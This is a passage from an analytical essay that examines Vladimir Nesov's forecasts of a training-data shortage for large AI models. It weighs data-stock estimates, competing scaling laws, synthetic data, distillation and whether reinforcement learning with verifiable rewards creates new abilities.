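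The difference in scale is a bigger problem. Nesov first applied the rule to a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, which by his figures would need a model with 93T active parameters trained for 5 epochs on 180T tokens. He called measurements at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs "not very convincing" as evidence about such a run, and noted that he was extrapolating over ten orders of magnitude. He found the rule reasonable mainly because about 5 epochs was already a familiar figure for scarce data. The rule is plausible as a forecast of how much repetition developers will use, but its predictions of model size deserve less trust.

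### How much data is there?

Nesov's 200T and Epoch AI's 300T measure different things. Nesov counts unique tokens of all kinds, before any repetition. Epoch AI counts only public human text, removes text too poor to use, and then multiplies the rest to allow for several epochs. Multiplying its 300T by 5 epochs would therefore count the repetition twice. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 100T to 1,000T.

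Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web pages indexed by Google hold about 510T tokens of text, with a 95% interval from 130T to 2,100T. They judged that developers can train on 10% to 40% of web text, once duplicates are removed, without much loss of performance. That share of 510T is roughly 50T to 200T unique tokens, so Nesov's figure of 100T is close to the middle of the range.

Villalobos and colleagues put the web's images at the equivalent of 300T tokens and its video at 1,350T, before any filtering. Nesov's figure of 100T for non-text data is much smaller. Private messages and closed social media platforms might hold a further 2,000T tokens of text, but Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use much of it, because of privacy law, lower quality and the number of companies that control it.

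The two forecasts differ much more about demand. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 20 tokens per parameter and expected developers to use up the stock in about 2028, with a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, the same stock would support a run of only about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, less than he expects a 2027 model to use.

Disclosed datasets are far smaller than any of these estimates. Those of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, for instance, are about a fifth of the 200T that Nesov assumes. The leading American companies do not publish their figures, and a commenter on his 2026 forecast suggested that their datasets could be very large if they include images, video and code gathered from users. Nobody outside the companies can check this, so the 200T is an assumption about what developers could assemble.

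### The dispute over sparsity and the Farseer law

The same commenter disagreed with Nesov about how sparse the largest models would be and urged him to replace the Chinchilla law with a newer one called Farseer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, derived it from about 1,000 models. In the Chinchilla formula, extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In Farseer, that reduction can depend on model size, but the formula has nine fitted constants instead of five. Farseer's average error in predicting the results of larger runs was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla.

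Farseer also predicts that the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, which would bring the data wall closer. Li and colleagues point out that this matches how developers trained recent Llama and Qwen models. The match is weak support for the prediction, because developers often overtrain models on purpose.

Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments went no higher than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and that the rest was extrapolation. He said he was not defending the Chinchilla formula, and that his 240 tokens per parameter was already far from Chinchilla's 20. He expected the optimal ratio to be fairly stable as compute grows, took whatever measurements of it he could find, and applied them up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs.

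He argued that sparsity increases the need for data in proportion to its benefits. By his reading of the Apple paper, 8x sparsity is equivalent to 3 times the compute and triples the optimal ratio, while 30x is equivalent to 6 times the compute and raises the ratio sixfold. Very sparse models therefore lose some of their advantage when data is scarce. He attributed the high sparsity of Chinese models to limited compute and to hardware that can serve only about 1T parameters in total. Abnar and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that when the total number of parameters is fixed, the best level of sparsity generally falls as the training budget grows.

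The commenter found these arguments quite convincing and became more open to lower sparsity in the largest models. The commenter was unsure that Farseer's nine-constant formula was the right one, but still thought that fitting the data required a more complicated formula than Chinchilla's and that the optimal ratio should rise with compute. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.17% of the variation in the Farseer data, but its remaining errors followed a clear pattern that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

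A later analysis by Meta researchers supports the commenter about the formula but not about the direction of the trend. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 302 of the Farseer results and confirmed that it is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. Adding one constant corrected most of the error. In their analysis, however, the optimal ratio in the Farseer data falls as compute grows, roughly as compute to the power −0.11. Estimates taken directly from the measured losses, without their formula, also fell. On Meta's own training runs, the same formula implies that the ratio rises.

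Videau and colleagues conclude that whether the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute depends on the data and the model design. Extending their two fits from 10²¹ to 10²⁸ FLOPs would cut the ratio to about a sixth in one case and triple it in the other. Because the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of the ratio, it would be between 0.4 and 1.8 times what a constant ratio predicts. Nesov's assumption of a stable ratio lies between these results, so it is a sensible default, but the shortfalls he projects remain uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

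### How confident is Nesov?

Nesov's baseline expectation is that text will run short by 2030, but he is not highly confident of this. His estimates of how much text a model needs come from research published before the leading companies became secretive, and most of those researchers assumed unlimited data. The companies now have a strong reason to look for methods that need less text, and he thinks a few years of deliberate search might let them avoid a shortage until at least 2030.

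## What can synthetic data and reinforcement learning add?

A developer who runs short of natural text can train on text that models have written or rewritten, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or train on video, which is plentiful on the web. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, needs much less text, but it requires problems whose answers a program can check. Nesov has discussed all of these, and he pays most attention to reinforcement learning because he thinks the pace of progress after 2028 may depend on it.

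### Text written by models

Synthetic text can help even if it contains no new knowledge. Language models learn much less from each page than people do, so a clearer or more varied account of known facts might improve them. Nesov allowed for this in June 2024, when he argued that better training from each token would be valuable regardless of who wrote it. The danger is that a model writes its own mistakes into the data. As a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* put it, a developer can't just have a model write 1,000 trillion tokens, train on them and get a better model.

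Nesov didn't find Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained heavily on synthetic data, convincing evidence for or against the approach, though some people saw it as proof that it works. He pointed out that developers can greatly raise a model's scores on tasks with checkable answers without making it more capable in general. Similarly, he argued that AlphaZero's mastery of board games by playing against itself doesn't imply that scaling up its methods would lead to general superintelligence. He thought the training behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was a more promising way to find the truth in fields where answers are hard to check. His evidence, which is fairly weak, was that by some accounts o1's methods of reasoning also worked outside technical subjects.

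He also doubts that better data will keep helping as models grow. In the same set of comments he wrote that there was enough data until 2026–2028, "but not enough good data". Nesov later added in his shortform that better data preparation stops helping once larger models need more data. A developer can train a small model on only the best few trillion tokens, but a model that needs hundreds of trillions must also be trained on mediocre text. The 2025 remark, apparently also his, makes the same point about synthetic text, warning that filler could be worse than a 60th pass over the best tokens. This is a reasonable warning about bad filler, but no experiment compared filler with that much repetition.

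Good synthetic text might also show connections that ordinary pretraining misses. A model learns mostly from how tokens within one document relate to each other. A research paper and the program that implements it are usually in separate documents, but a model trained on such pairs could write new text that links them. How much this could add at the scale of Nesov's forecasts is uncertain.

### Distillation and video

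In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger model, its teacher, assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information about each position in the text than the actual next token alone, which is all that ordinary pretraining uses. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov cited Google's Gemma 2, where distillation seemed to give similar performance with half as many tokens.

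The teacher only has to make predictions, so running it once over its own training data takes about a third as much compute as one epoch of training, or a fifteenth as much as a five-epoch run. Nesov's example was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 60 epochs on the 16 trillion tokens of Llama 3. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and he estimated that running the largest Llama 3 model over the text would take about the same amount. At two operations per parameter for each token, it would take roughly twice that, which a large company could still afford.

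Distillation is useful for small models, which Nesov expects to reach the data wall first. But the largest model has no larger model to learn from, so distillation does little for the training runs in his forecasts.

Nesov expected developers to turn to video when text ran short. A commenter, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objected that the current method of pretraining suits text much better. A typical vocabulary has perhaps 65,000 tokens, so a model can give each one a probability, but there are far too many possible video frames to do the same. LeCun thinks that people and animals predict an abstract summary of what they will see next, not the exact image, and the commenter thought it unclear how to do this efficiently in machine learning. Developers can still train on video, but the number of video tokens doesn't show how much a language model would gain from them.

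### Does RLVR teach models anything new?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which DeepSeek described in its report on R1, is the publicly known way to train reasoning models. The model writes several long attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. People have to supply problems and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to write the solutions.

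In May 2025 Nesov asked whether RLVR creates new abilities or mostly elicits ones the model already has from pretraining. If it mostly elicits existing abilities, the pretrained model limits what RLVR can achieve. Developers would have to improve pretraining to get past that limit, so the shortage of text would hold back reasoning models too.

He suspected this partly because there was no public evidence that RLVR kept working beyond a modest amount of training, or that its benefits spread far beyond competition mathematics and programming. He also cited s1, a project in which researchers trained ordinary chatbot models on just 1,000 worked solutions and brought them to about the level of models trained directly with RLVR. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the models probably had most of the ability already.

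His main evidence was *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This measure can separate reliability from range. Suppose that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, solves each problem in a test 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves 60% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest.

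| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 400 | 98% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made the model thirty times better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it after about 91 attempts because the base model occasionally solves problems that the trained model never does.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The RLVR-trained models did better than their base models with few attempts and worse with many, and the curves crossed somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The crossing point barely moved when they changed the details of the training method, but it moved towards fewer attempts as they extended training from 150 to 450 steps.

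Nesov concluded from this last result that the score at which a base model matches a lightly trained RLVR model might be an upper limit for much more heavily trained ones. If the curves cross earlier as training continues, they cross at a lower score, because the base model has had fewer attempts. He thought such a limit would be crippling, because base models were unreliable on many important tasks even with 400 attempts.

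The experiment ran for only 450 steps, so it does not establish a limit for all RLVR. Nesov thought that with much more compute, RLVR might create new abilities, as reinforcement learning did for AlphaZero. Pass@k can also overstate how capable or useful a model is, because the model may guess some answers correctly by luck and, as Nesov noted, a user often cannot tell which of several hundred attempts is right. A model that went from 1% to 30% correct on the first attempt would be far more useful even if it had learned nothing new.

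A commenter raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes computer-checkable proofs, as a possible counterexample. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, its score rose from 86.6% with 1,024 attempts to 88.9% with 8,192. Someone, apparently Nesov, replied that nobody had given the base model the same number of attempts. The comparison would also have to account for the prover's other kinds of training and for RLVR-trained models writing longer answers. These objections are fair, and they mean that a finished model's impressive results can't show on their own whether RLVR created the ability.

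### When Nesov would expect a long slowdown

Nesov's argument in *Slowdown After 2028* is conditional. He calculated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55 times a year, mostly because companies' spending on them was growing by a factor of 2.35 each year. On that trend, such a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not afford without a transformative commercial success.

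Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov revised that date to around 2045 after commenters pointed out that companies would still get richer. Another commenter expected progress to lag behind compute, so people would clearly notice the slowdown only in 2031 or 2032.

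For progress to slow this much, RLVR would have to fail to create sufficiently general new abilities. Pretraining with the compute available around 2030, together with easy improvements in the software around the models, would also have to fall short of the crucial thresholds. Progress might then take decades, with no new supply of natural text to help. Nesov wrote in the comments that he did not particularly expect this, but he published the post because he couldn't confidently rule it out.

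### How the doubt about RLVR has fared

In spring 2025, Nesov called the scaling of R1-style training "a specific crux" for his forecasts. He wanted to know what would happen if developers did much more of it, and which inputs would run short. He guessed that people could start to answer these questions from public data within a few months to a year, though in the May post he allowed until 2028 for most of the uncertainty to be resolved.

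By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A base model would be very unlikely to produce such a proof in a few hundred attempts, so the low ceiling that Nesov feared does not hold for these systems as a whole. RLVR was not the only cause, because developers had also built larger base models, let them work on each problem for much longer, and given them tools and ways of checking their work. The fear that reasoning models would soon stop improving now looks mistaken, but it is still hard to say what RLVR itself adds.

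If RLVR does succeed at the scale of pretraining, Nesov thinks models might learn most of their important abilities directly from it. The quality of pretraining would then matter less, although models would still need some pretraining to get started. He expects that abilities learned this way would hardly show up in the loss on ordinary text. His forecasts of the data shortfall would still describe how much text a compute-optimal run needs, but a shortfall would do less damage.

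### Has pretraining already stalled?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining compute "stalled out" and that reinforcement learning became the new trend from late 2024. He is pessimistic about that trend too. According to Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, he thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer answers. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, the compute a model uses when answering. Developers pay for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, so gains from longer answers would stay expensive. Epoch AI agrees with much of this but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly,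 and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

In early 2025, Nesov gave a different explanation for why pretraining seemed to have stalled. He estimated that the raw compute behind the best models had grown only about fivefold since the original GPT-4, from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOPs. Even with better algorithms, he thought a deployed model might have had only about 9 times GPT-4's effective compute. He expected training systems in 2028–2029 to provide about 2,500 times GPT-4's raw compute, or 10,000 to 25,000 times its effective compute with better algorithms. If these figures are right, users had not yet seen what a large increase in pretraining compute could do, so a disappointing model in 2024 was poor evidence about models in 2028.

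The two positions are partly compatible. Ord describes a period in which the compute behind released models grew slowly, and Nesov's figures also show slow growth. They disagree about whether this slow growth reveals anything lasting. The lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) shows a similar split within the industry. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted the end of pretraining in its current form because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals was promoting a product and did not say how much of the gain came from extra compute, but his remark still counts against a general stall.

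### Training new base models on the results

One commenter on Nesov's 2025 post proposed a method that could get past the ceiling even if RLVR only elicits existing abilities. Suppose RLVR teaches a model to solve on its first attempt the problems its base model could solve within 100 attempts. The developer could have the improved model write a large amount of training data, then train a new base model on it until the new model does equally well on its first attempt before any RLVR. With 100 attempts the new model should do better still, so another round of RLVR could improve its first attempts again, and the developer could repeat the process.

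This works only if the new base model can solve more problems in 100 attempts than the old one could. The results of Yue and colleagues are a reason to worry that it won't. In the invented example above, the RLVR-trained model solves almost no additional problems after its tenth attempt, and a base model trained mainly on its output might fail on the same problems. The commenter recognized this risk and noted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, apparently had blind spots for tactics it had never discovered. Involving people or several different models in producing the data might help. The commenter found the proposal most plausible for mathematics and programming, and thought that in other sciences the AI would have to run experiments to find out what is true.

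DeepSeek showed that passing on reasoning skills can take little data when it trained smaller models on 800,000 samples generated by R1. A commenter on *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, estimated that this was 1 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a typical pretraining dataset. The commenter thought generating good data was harder, since developers could mostly build reliable checkers only for "toy technical problems".

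The small size of the R1 dataset is encouraging, but it also shows how far synthetic reasoning data is from replacing web text. By Nesov's 2025 estimate, a model with 32x sparsity trained in 2028–2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which is 140,000 times the upper estimate for the R1 data. Synthetic reasoning would have to be far more useful per token than ordinary text to make up the difference.

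Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the text they already have. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2026) had models write out reasoning before predicting what comes next in ordinary text, and rewarded reasoning that improved the prediction. This needs no separate answer checker, because the text supplies the answer. On eight mathematics and science tests, the method raised the average score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters by 19%. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the overall average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. The smaller model trained with this method still outperformed the version trained without it after both received the same later training.

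According to NVIDIA's *RLP* page, the smaller model also scored 17% higher than one that had continued with ordinary pretraining, and the larger model achieved its gain with about 200 billion fewer tokens. That saving is tiny compared with the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen 3. Practice at reasoning should also help most on mathematics and science tests. The method uses much more compute for each token of text, because the model writes its reasoning before it predicts. Developers might do better to spend that compute on a larger model or more epochs. The case for RLP is stronger when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, as Nesov expects from about 2028.
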